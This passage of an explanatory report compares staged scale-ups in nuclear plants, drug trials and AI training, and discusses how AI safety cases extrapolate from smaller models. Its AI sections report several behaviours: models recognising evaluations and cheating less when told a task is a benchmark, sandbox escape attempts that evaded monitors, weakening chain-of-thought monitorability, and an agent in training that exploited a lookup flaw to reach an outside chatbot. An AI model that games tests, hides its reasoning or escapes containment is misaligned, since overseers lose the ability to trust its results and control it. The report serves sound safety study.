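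For the second vessel, ONR used a lighter and much quicker procedure with a single inspection, according to ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026). It relied on the confidence it had gained in the company's arrangements during the first installation. This is reasonable for the lifting, which the same organisation had already done once. But evidence about the steel has to come from each vessel's own records, because the second vessel could have flaws the first did not.

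### A margin of 500 that did not protect anyone

Drug trials are a harder test of staging, because the first stage already puts people at risk. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody the company TeGenero had developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that dose. Attarwala (2010) recounts in *TGN1412* that all six soon had life-threatening reactions and organ failure. The first man had begun to react before the sixth received the drug.

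TGN1412 attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activated them without the second signal they normally need. The men's T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that drive inflammation. Explanations differ for why the monkeys did not react. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of dose prediction, points to CD28 being on a different set of T cells in humans than in monkeys. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to different receptors.

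In the simplest model of binding, dividing the monkeys' dose by 500 also lowered the share of receptors occupied by only about a tenth. In that model, a dose D occupies a share D/(D + K) of the receptors, where K is the dose that occupies half of them. According to *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, an expert group calculated that the men's dose occupied about 86 to 91 percent of their CD28 receptors. If it was 90 percent, K is about 0.011 milligrams per kilogram, and the monkeys' dose would have occupied 99.98 percent.

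Later measurements put the men's receptor occupancy at roughly 45 to 80 percent. Even at 45 percent, the dose would have had to be about seven times smaller to occupy only a tenth of the receptors, and at 90 percent about 80 times smaller.

TeGenero's human dose was far below the dose that was safe for monkeys, but the danger depended on how strongly human T cells would respond, so nobody could know how large a margin would have been enough. Gordon Duff's expert group provisionally concluded that the animal studies met the formal requirements but had not predicted a safe human dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*.

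### What European guidance changed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007. It revised the guidance after a French trial of a drug from the company Bial killed one healthy volunteer and seriously injured five others, according to VBB's *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017).

The revised text, EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), uses three reference doses. The first is the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals. The second is the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any biological effect in humans, estimated partly from tests on human cells. The third is the dose at which the drug becomes pharmacologically active, and a healthy volunteer's first dose should normally be below it. The company chooses which of the three to start from based on how uncertain the animal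 evidence is, then usually applies a further safety factor.

*Beyond Body Weight* describes the lowest-effect approach as mandatory for high-risk biological drugs, but the 2017 text leaves more room for judgement. Accounts also differ on how TeGenero chose the dose of TGN1412. Attarwala writes that the company took the lowest expected effect into account, whereas *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* describes the dose as based on the level without observed harm. The second account fits better with a dose that occupied about half the receptors or more.

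Under the guidance, one volunteer normally gets the drug first, sometimes alongside another who gets a placebo. The researchers then wait and review the results before treating the rest of the group. They must also review each group's results before moving to the next. The trial plan must state the largest permitted dose increase and a maximum exposure. If a result at a given dose meets a rule for stopping the increases, the researchers may not repeat that dose.

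These pauses protect people even when the dose calculation is wrong. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that Duff's group had already recommended giving the first dose to one person and allowing time for reactions. The reactions to TGN1412 came so quickly that a pause of a few hours would probably have limited the harm to one man.

### How much trouble-free running earns the next step

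Suppose serious failures occur independently at a constant average rate λ. The chance of seeing none in a time T is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λT = 3.0, so after a time T with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. This is the continuous version of the zero-failure bound used for fuel-cell clusters. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T.

If 50 new units run for a year without a serious failure, T is 50 unit-years and the bound is 0.06 failures per unit per year. Even at that rate, running 500 units for a year in the next stage would mean 30 failures. In general, if the next stage has r times as many unit-years as all the running so far, the bound allows an average of 3r failures in it. Pooling the units also assumes that they do not share faults or get worse with age, and one year of running provides no evidence about the second year.

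Very low failure rates take impractically long to demonstrate through operation alone. A common target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this through operation alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about software in 1993. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites them on the infeasible amount of testing needed to show very small failure rates. Most of the confidence in such a rate has to come from something other than operating time, such as a design simple enough to check completely.

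Conservative Bayesian inference combines that kind of confidence with a clean record. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor has, but the conservative version needs only a partial belief about the rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the method covers every full set of probabilities consistent with that belief and reports the worst result.

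*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70 percent confident contains no faults. Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the running so far. The chance that the next stage is also clean is then:

(0.7 + 0.3y^(1+r)) / (0.7 + 0.3y)

The worst value of y corresponds to a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. If the next stage is as long as all the running so far, that value is about 0.46, and the chance of completing the stage without a failure is at least 91 percent.

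| Next stage compared with all running so far | Average failures that the 3/T bound allows | Lowest chance of a clean stage, starting from 70 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.3 | 99% |
| The same | 3 | 91% |
| Ten times | 30 | 77% |

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini turned this into a plan for self-driving cars, which they call confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the operator starts with a small deployment, which limits the early risk. Running without incident then raises the worst-case chance of another incident-free period, and the size of the next deployment depends on that chance. If engineers change the software, the earlier running counts only under extra assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement.

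The method still depends on the initial 70 percent, which an assessor has to justify without the running record. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also found that when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, confidence can rise with clean tests, peak and then fall towards zero. A likely reason is that, as a clean run gets very long, it becomes more plausible that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. More clean tests do not undermine confidence if the system might be completely free of faults, because that would also explain the clean run. Regulators should therefore ask how varied the running was as well as how long it lasted.

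### When the stages do not reveal the harm in time

Some harm appears only at the last step, because a problem with a threshold can be absent at 75 percent power and serious at 100. A battery pile slightly below its critical size, for example, warms up and then settles. The NRC's guide schedules several tests at full power, including a turbine trip and the sudden loss of the plant's whole electrical load. In boiling-water reactors, steam flow can set up vibrations that damage the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam. Operators measure the loads on the dryer as the power rises and reduce the power if they might reach the structural limits. These measurements give operators more warning than a simple pass at each power level, but only of effects that somebody has thought to measure.

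Harm can also take longer to appear than a stage lasts. Attarwala describes a pilot study that gave fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, to 43 patients for two or four weeks. The first examinations found no liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver damage and a dangerous build-up of acid. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with transplants.

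The drug had probably damaged the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes this damage to a transporter found only in humans. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Attarwala reports that infected woodchucks later developed similar injuries, starting around the twelfth week. A longer animal study could have revealed the danger, but repeating the four-week stage with more patients might not have. A stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, or check for an early sign of it.

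People under pressure may loosen a threshold when a result comes close to it. This is hard to detect afterwards because the record may contain only a revised limit and a technical justification. ONR recorded an ordinary scheduling reason for the deferrals at Hinkley Point C, so they are not evidence of such pressure, but a company under pressure could use the same procedure. EMA's guidance makes it harder to loosen a threshold by requiring a formal amendment for any change outside the criteria set in advance. For contentious decisions, ONR can ask at least two other senior people for written opinions, and they may not confer until all have replied.

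Money already spent weakens a hold point even if everyone is honest. British operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of an improvement against its benefit. A change that costs £1 million on a drawing might cost £100 million once the concrete is in place, and the company could then argue that the change is no longer reasonably practicable. ONR's permissioning guidance warns about such "reverse" risk arguments. It allows hold points during construction, before there is any nuclear hazard, partly to keep companies from closing off safer options. The most useful hold point is therefore often just before a large or irreversible expense. At Kemmerer, by contrast, the hardest questions will come up when the plant is largely built.

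### Writing a stop condition that works

A regulator can guard against many of these failures by writing the reasons to stop before the stage begins. A usable stop condition has four parts:

- A measured quantity. It should follow the harm itself or an early sign of it. For TGN1412, the response of human T cells would have been a better choice than the dose that monkeys tolerated.
- A value. "Unexpected results" leaves too much room for argument. The value should also leave time to act, allowing for measurement error and for harm that continues after the stop.
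- A person with authority. Someone has to be able to stop the work without first winning an argument with those who would lose money by it. Where harm can develop within seconds, an automatic system should do it, as with a reactor's shutdown.
- An action that can still be taken. Stopping fialuridine after 13 weeks could not remove the drug from patients' cells, whereas a crew loading fuel can simply leave the next piece out.

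For Project Jupiter, such a condition could apply after the first 300 clusters. The department would choose 59 of them at random and measure their carbon monoxide emissions. If any emitted more than 0.0232 pounds per megawatt-hour, the average rate at which the finished station would reach the 250-ton threshold, the head of the state's air bureau would halt further installation. The operator would then test the clusters that share a production batch or sulphur unit with the one that exceeded the limit, and installation would resume only with the bureau's written agreement. The permit would also have to bar the data centre from relying on clusters the bureau had not yet approved, because otherwise a halt would leave it short of power.

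## What smaller AI models have revealed about larger ones

Before training a much larger AI model, a developer has evidence only from its smaller ones. Researchers have spent years recording how language models change with size. Forecasts from small models have been very accurate for the average error in predicting text, but much less accurate for particular abilities.

### A formula for the loss

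A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln(p). The loss is the average of this error over many tokens. A model with a loss of 1.79 does as well as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens each time.

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of models of different sizes. The best-known one for loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 after training more than 400 models:

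L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For the imaginary model that Buhl and colleagues describe, with one trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.082, or about 1.81. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to 1.69 + 0.015 + 0.043, or about 1.75. The part that training can reduce would halve, but the total would fall by only 3 percent. This is equivalent to going from a choice among 6.1 equally likely tokens to a choice among 5.7.

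This formula is an empirical fit, unlike the gravity group that set the speed of the water in APEX, and its constants are less certain than they look. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted it in 2024, using data recovered from the original paper's charts, and got different constants. With these, the same hundredfold step lowers the loss by 0.035 instead of 0.057. The largest models in the original fit had about 16 billion parameters, so a model with ten trillion would be about 600 times larger.

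### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test of such a formula. OpenAI fitted a curve to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own computer code, and the prediction was accurate.

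The report also forecast a coding score, from models with up to a thousandth of the compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of attempts in which the model's program works. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) shrank as a power of the compute, C:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast because small models solved them too rarely to measure a pass rate. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for one group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

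A 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold step is far larger than the tenfold or hundredfold step that a developer usually has to justify, so this result was impressive. But it covered problems that the small models could sometimes solve, and a reviewer worried about a dangerous ability cares most about tasks like the 15 that OpenAI left out. The same report also shows that trends can reverse as models grow. On a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

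### How often task scores follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often loss predicts what a model can do. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether the scores followed this curve:

y = a·e^(cx) + b

In this formula, y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts text kept out of its training, and a, b and c are fitted to each task. As models got better at predicting text, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

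Even the smooth trends depended on how the researchers set up the comparison. On a question-answering task called CoQA, changing the held-out text from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training collections looked better. When two research groups tested CommonsenseQA with different model designs and different numbers of answer choices, scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. On another task, BoolQ, one group's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it.

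The 39 percent figure describes one collection of common benchmarks, so it is not the probability that a particular dangerous ability will scale smoothly. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. Still, given this result, the developer should have to show that a trend exists for the task in question, using the same test on models of several sizes, before extending it.

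Forecasts of how AI capabilities will grow over time have also been wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projections again. At the earlier rate, task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the later rate 5.9-fold. These trends measure progress against time instead of compute, so they combine the effect of larger models with every other improvement developers made.

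### Fifty steps without a mistake

A smooth fall in a model's error rate can still produce a sudden rise in its success at long tasks. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, and each tenfold rise in compute halves the error rate per step. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is (1 − error rate)^50.

| Training compute | Error per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Chance of no success in 100 attempts |
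|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 28% | Almost nil |

The model with ten units of compute will most likely fail all 100 attempts, and a developer might report that it cannot do the task. But a model a hundred times larger succeeds more than a quarter of the time, even though the error per step fell steadily between the two sizes, without a sudden change. The 100 failures also don't prove that the smaller model cannot do the task, because under the zero-failure bound used for fuel-cell clusters, they are consistent with a success rate of up to 3 percent.

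Counting steps would have given much better warning. If each attempt ends at the first mistake, 100 attempts by the ten-unit model contain about 1,000 steps and 100 mistakes, enough to measure the error per step to within about two percentage points. If that error keeps halving as before, the model a hundred times larger would be forecast to succeed in between 22 and 36 percent of attempts.

The trend is a larger source of uncertainty. If each tenfold rise in compute divided the error by 1.5 instead of 2, the larger model would succeed 10 percent of the time. If it divided the error by 3, the model would succeed 57 percent of the time. A developer therefore needs to measure the error at several model sizes. The calculation also fails if a later step requires something the small model never does, because the early steps then provide little evidence about that step.

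Developers' rules for when to test usually assume that a weaker, related ability will appear before the dangerous one. It does in this example, where the ten-unit model would get through the first 25 steps in about 7 of 100 attempts, a clear warning. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers cannot generally count on this. A model might acquire the dangerous ability without needing the weaker one, or acquire both at about the same time. They conclude that developers cannot rigorously justify relying on a gap between the two, because there is no way to predict how much compute separates them, or whether any does.

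### Is the jump in the model or in the measure?

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent cases of emergence come from all-or-nothing scoring. When a model adds two four-digit numbers, an exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Counting the wrong digits instead shows steady improvement as models get larger. Similarly, in the 50-step task, the number of completed tasks jumps even though the error per step falls steadily.

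Other researchers found jumps in performance that remain when the measure changes. Lourie and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on certain tasks was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even on measures that give partial credit.

AISI's hacking tests show the uses and limits of partial credit. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never completed it. The gap in average progress was much smaller, with Mythos Preview completing 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completing 16.

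If every step were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, those averages would imply complete attacks in about 46 percent of runs for Mythos Preview and 22 percent for Opus 4.6. Both models completed the attack less often than that. With only ten runs, this could be bad luck, but the later steps may be harder, in which case a forecast based on average progress would be too high.

The debate matters less to a regulator than it might seem. A smoother measure makes forecasting easier, so testers should record partial progress wherever they can. But the harm comes from the completed attack, however gradually the error per step declined. Measuring partial progress also requires knowing the steps in advance, and an attacker may not follow them.

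### Two jumps in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with interactive environments whose rules a player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

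The other jump came in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test. It took five months to build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

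| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. With eleven successes in eleven runs, the true success rate could also be as low as 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even so, the gap between the two generations is not small. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer.

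Tests with graded difficulty show the same change as a large improvement on abilities the earlier model already had. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, called Elite. On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, the average rose from 27 to 59 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on Zero Energy was therefore a poor guide to how close models were to succeeding, and the zeros on Elite challenges may be too.

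### How much of this is compute?

The published results do not separate the effect of training compute from the effects of other changes. The forecast for GPT-4 worked partly because OpenAI trained the small models the same way as the large one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are finished products, and may differ in data and training methods as well as size. They may also belong to different product lines, since the GPT-6.2 generation includes both an Astra and a Sol.

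Some of the improvement needed no extra training. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the test setup raised one model's score by almost 30 points. In the 50-step example, if engineers gave the ten-unit model a tool that caught and fixed half its mistakes, its error per step would fall to 5 percent. Its success rate would rise from 0.5 to 8 percent, the same gain as from ten times the training compute. Results also depend on how many tokens testers allow. AISI's estimates of task length assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while some runs on The Last Ones used up to 100 million.

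Barnett and Thiergart therefore want evaluators to track changes in a model's architecture, data and training setup as well as total compute. A reviewer can treat a tenfold increase in compute as the full measure of a scale-up only if those other factors stayed the same. If the developer also changed the training method, the smaller models no longer belong to the same series as the new one, and the curve fitted to them may not apply to it. Anthropic acknowledges a similar uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

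### From a thousand queries to a million

A model receives many more queries after release than in testing, even if it doesn't change. A tester might send it 1,000 queries and see no harmful answer. By the zero-failure bound, up to 0.3 percent of its answers could still be harmful, or three million in a billion. The bound counts each answer as either harmless or harmful, so it ignores how close the model came to giving a harmful one.

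Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour in question. Testers can measure very small probabilities without waiting for the behaviour to occur. For a specified piece of text, they can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's successive tokens. The researchers then take only the queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolate the trend among them to a larger number of queries.

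In essence, the method assumes that if p is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries, −ln(p) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. OpenAI's coding forecast had the same form, with compute in place of queries. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries produces the behaviour once in 1,000 tries, and the factor is 2. The forecast for the most dangerous query is then:

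- 3 percent among 10,000 queries
- 18 percent among 100,000
- 42 percent among a million

A test that ran each of the original 1,000 queries once would probably have found nothing. But the forecast is sensitive to the slope of the trend. With a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, the figure for a million queries would be 25 percent, and with 2.3 it would be 57 percent. Testers estimate that slope from a handful of extreme cases, so one odd query can shift the estimate. Any of the three figures would still be reason for a developer to look for the dangerous queries before release.

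Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast when bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, as the number of queries grew by up to three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion requests is a jump of six orders of magnitude. The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. If somebody invents a new way to trick the model, the highest probability of bad behaviour can rise without any warning in the test data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a related approach, in which developers try to reproduce the conditions of real use before release.

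Jones and colleagues' method forecasts how one model will behave over more queries. It does not forecast how a larger model would answer the same queries, so a developer increasing both model size and the number of queries has to make a separate argument for each.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these forecasts assume that a test measures the same thing at every size. A thermometer works the same way in a larger reactor, but an AI model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently. If only larger models can do this, a test that worked on small models gradually stops measuring ordinary behaviour as models grow.

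Studies disagree about how a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that this ability grew predictably with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models from three families and did not find the same steady growth. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is reading a test. In two families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's accuracy either fluctuated as size increased or was lower in larger models.

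The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. The 2025 study excluded the Qwen models because their results were anomalous, and it linked the anomaly to reports that the models had seen test questions during training. The 2026 study ran two checks for memorised test questions and found no evidence that memorisation explained its results. Excluding a family that does not fit makes any trend look more regular, even when there is a good reason to exclude it. The Gemma results also differ, although the two studies used different generations of the model. A probe shows only that the information is present inside the model, and the 2026 study found that probe results did not reliably match how the models behaved. Neither study supports a formula that a developer could extend to a model with a trillion parameters.

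Recent large models often recognise tests. AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found that in 96 percent of episodes it considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that an evaluator was reading that text.

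According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 percent, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. AISI counted episodes in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, while Anthropic counted transcripts in which internal signals linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how far this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

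In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single task chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference. But a developer who had run this check only on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that recognising a test hardly affected a model's behaviour, which would have been wrong for Fable 5.2.

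Recognising a test does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Stating only that an evaluation was under way made no significant difference. Stating what the evaluation was testing substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark. A reviewer therefore cannot apply a standard correction for recognition, and needs to know how each model interprets a given test.

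Testers often read a model's chain of thought to check whether it has noticed a test or is planning something harmful. That source of evidence is also weakening. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training. Developers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text quite accurately, so they can expect it to need to write down less of its reasoning, even if they cannot say how much less.

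Monitors that watch only a model's actions also have problems. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model), 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 percent of all episodes. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose 2026 technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* is the source of these figures, write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

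## Writing and judging a safety case for an AI model larger than any tested

An AI developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one can take the same steps as an applicant for a reactor or a battery installation. Parts of the work are easier, because the developer can copy its smaller models freely, test them thousands of times, and halt a training run without emergency cooling. The hard part is explaining why results from the smaller models should hold for the larger one.

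### The regulators' steps, applied to a training run

The developer first has to list how the new model and its use differ from what was tested. The list covers training compute, which the developer knows for each of its models, as well as the training data, the training method, the tools around the model and the number of copies that work together. The number of copies can increase by the largest factor. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI set 10,000 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If the safety tests used one agent at a time, this was a 10,000-fold scale-up with no change to the model.

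The next part of the safety case explains why the test results should apply to the untested model. AI developers have no equivalent of the equations that reactor engineers start from, so the closest substitute is a forecast that could turn out wrong. The developer fits a trend to its smaller models, records a prediction for a larger model left out of the fit, and then tests that model. A correct prediction shows that the trend held for one more step up in scale, but doesn't explain why.

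The tests should also differ in kind, so that they don't all fail for the same reason. Many evaluations set the model a task and score the answer, and all of these fail if the model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's August risk report uses several kinds of evidence to argue that a severe, undetected fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Its four supporting claims draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training processes actually used, and tests of the models themselves. The report rates the fault only "somewhat unlikely" based on two of these claims and "unlikely" based on the other two.

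Getting from there to "very unlikely" requires the four to have different sources of error, as the three facilities that modelled the AP600 mostly did.

A margin is measured from a limit, and AI has no agreed limit like the 2,200°F for fuel cladding. In Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case, the risk is unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a one-in-ten-million chance of happening each year. No test measures that chance directly, so the developer has to choose something measurable, such as a maximum success rate at a task, and argue that a model scoring below that maximum keeps the risk below the limit.

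Developers can stop a training run at any stage, but they have to notice a problem and act on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it automatically stops a job if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. The automatic rule probably matters more, because most of the delay in September came after a person had started checking.

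### An inability argument, premise by premise

An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the claim that a model cannot do the harmful thing, even if it tries or somebody asks it to. For a model larger than any tested, the argument needs roughly the following premises, which combine the sketch by Buhl and colleagues with assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list:

1. The developer has found all the important ways in which a model could cause the harm.
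2. Any model that could cause the harm would also do well on the test.
3. The testers got the best performance they could out of the tested model.
4. The tested model scored below a stated ceiling.
5. The larger model will also score below the ceiling (the transfer premise).
6. Better prompts and tools will not lift the larger model over the ceiling while the case is in force.

The transfer premise is that results from the model testers have will also apply to the larger one, which nobody has trained. This premise has to cover more than the test score, because the larger model might cause harm in a way the smaller one could not, or without the skill that the test measures. It might also hide an ability that the smaller model showed openly. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the list of dangers, the test and the testers' methods will still be good enough at the new size.

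Barnett and Thiergart think that a developer might one day be able to justify the claim that its list of dangers from human misuse is complete, because the list only has to cover what malicious people could find. They see no feasible way to justify that claim for dangers from a model that acts on its own. They want regulators to halt development if a test reveals danger or if the developer cannot justify the premises of its argument. They say that nobody can yet rigorously justify several of these premises, so a strict regulator who followed their advice would reject most inability arguments for much larger models.

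### A tenfold step that the evidence does not support

Suppose a developer has trained models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations and wants to train one with 10^27. Completing the 50-step task described earlier would cause harm, so the safety case sets a limit of 20 percent on the chance of success. The 10^24 and 10^25 models made errors on 20 and 10 percent of steps, respectively. From these rates, the developer forecast 5 percent for the 10^26 model, whose result it had set aside to test the trend.

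| Training compute | Error per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24, measured | 20% | 0.001% |
| 10^25, measured | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10^26, forecast | 5% | 8% |
| 10^26, measured | 4% | 13% |
| 10^27, if errors halve again | 2% | 36% |
| 10^27, if errors fall at the latest rate | 1.6% | 45% |

The 10^26 model is below the ceiling, so the inability argument still works for it. But the forecast underestimated its capability, because errors fell by a factor of 2.5 over the last tenfold step instead of the predicted 2. At that rate the 10^27 model would succeed in about 45 percent of attempts, and even the original trend gives 36 percent. Both rates are above the ceiling, so the inability argument fails for the next tenfold step.

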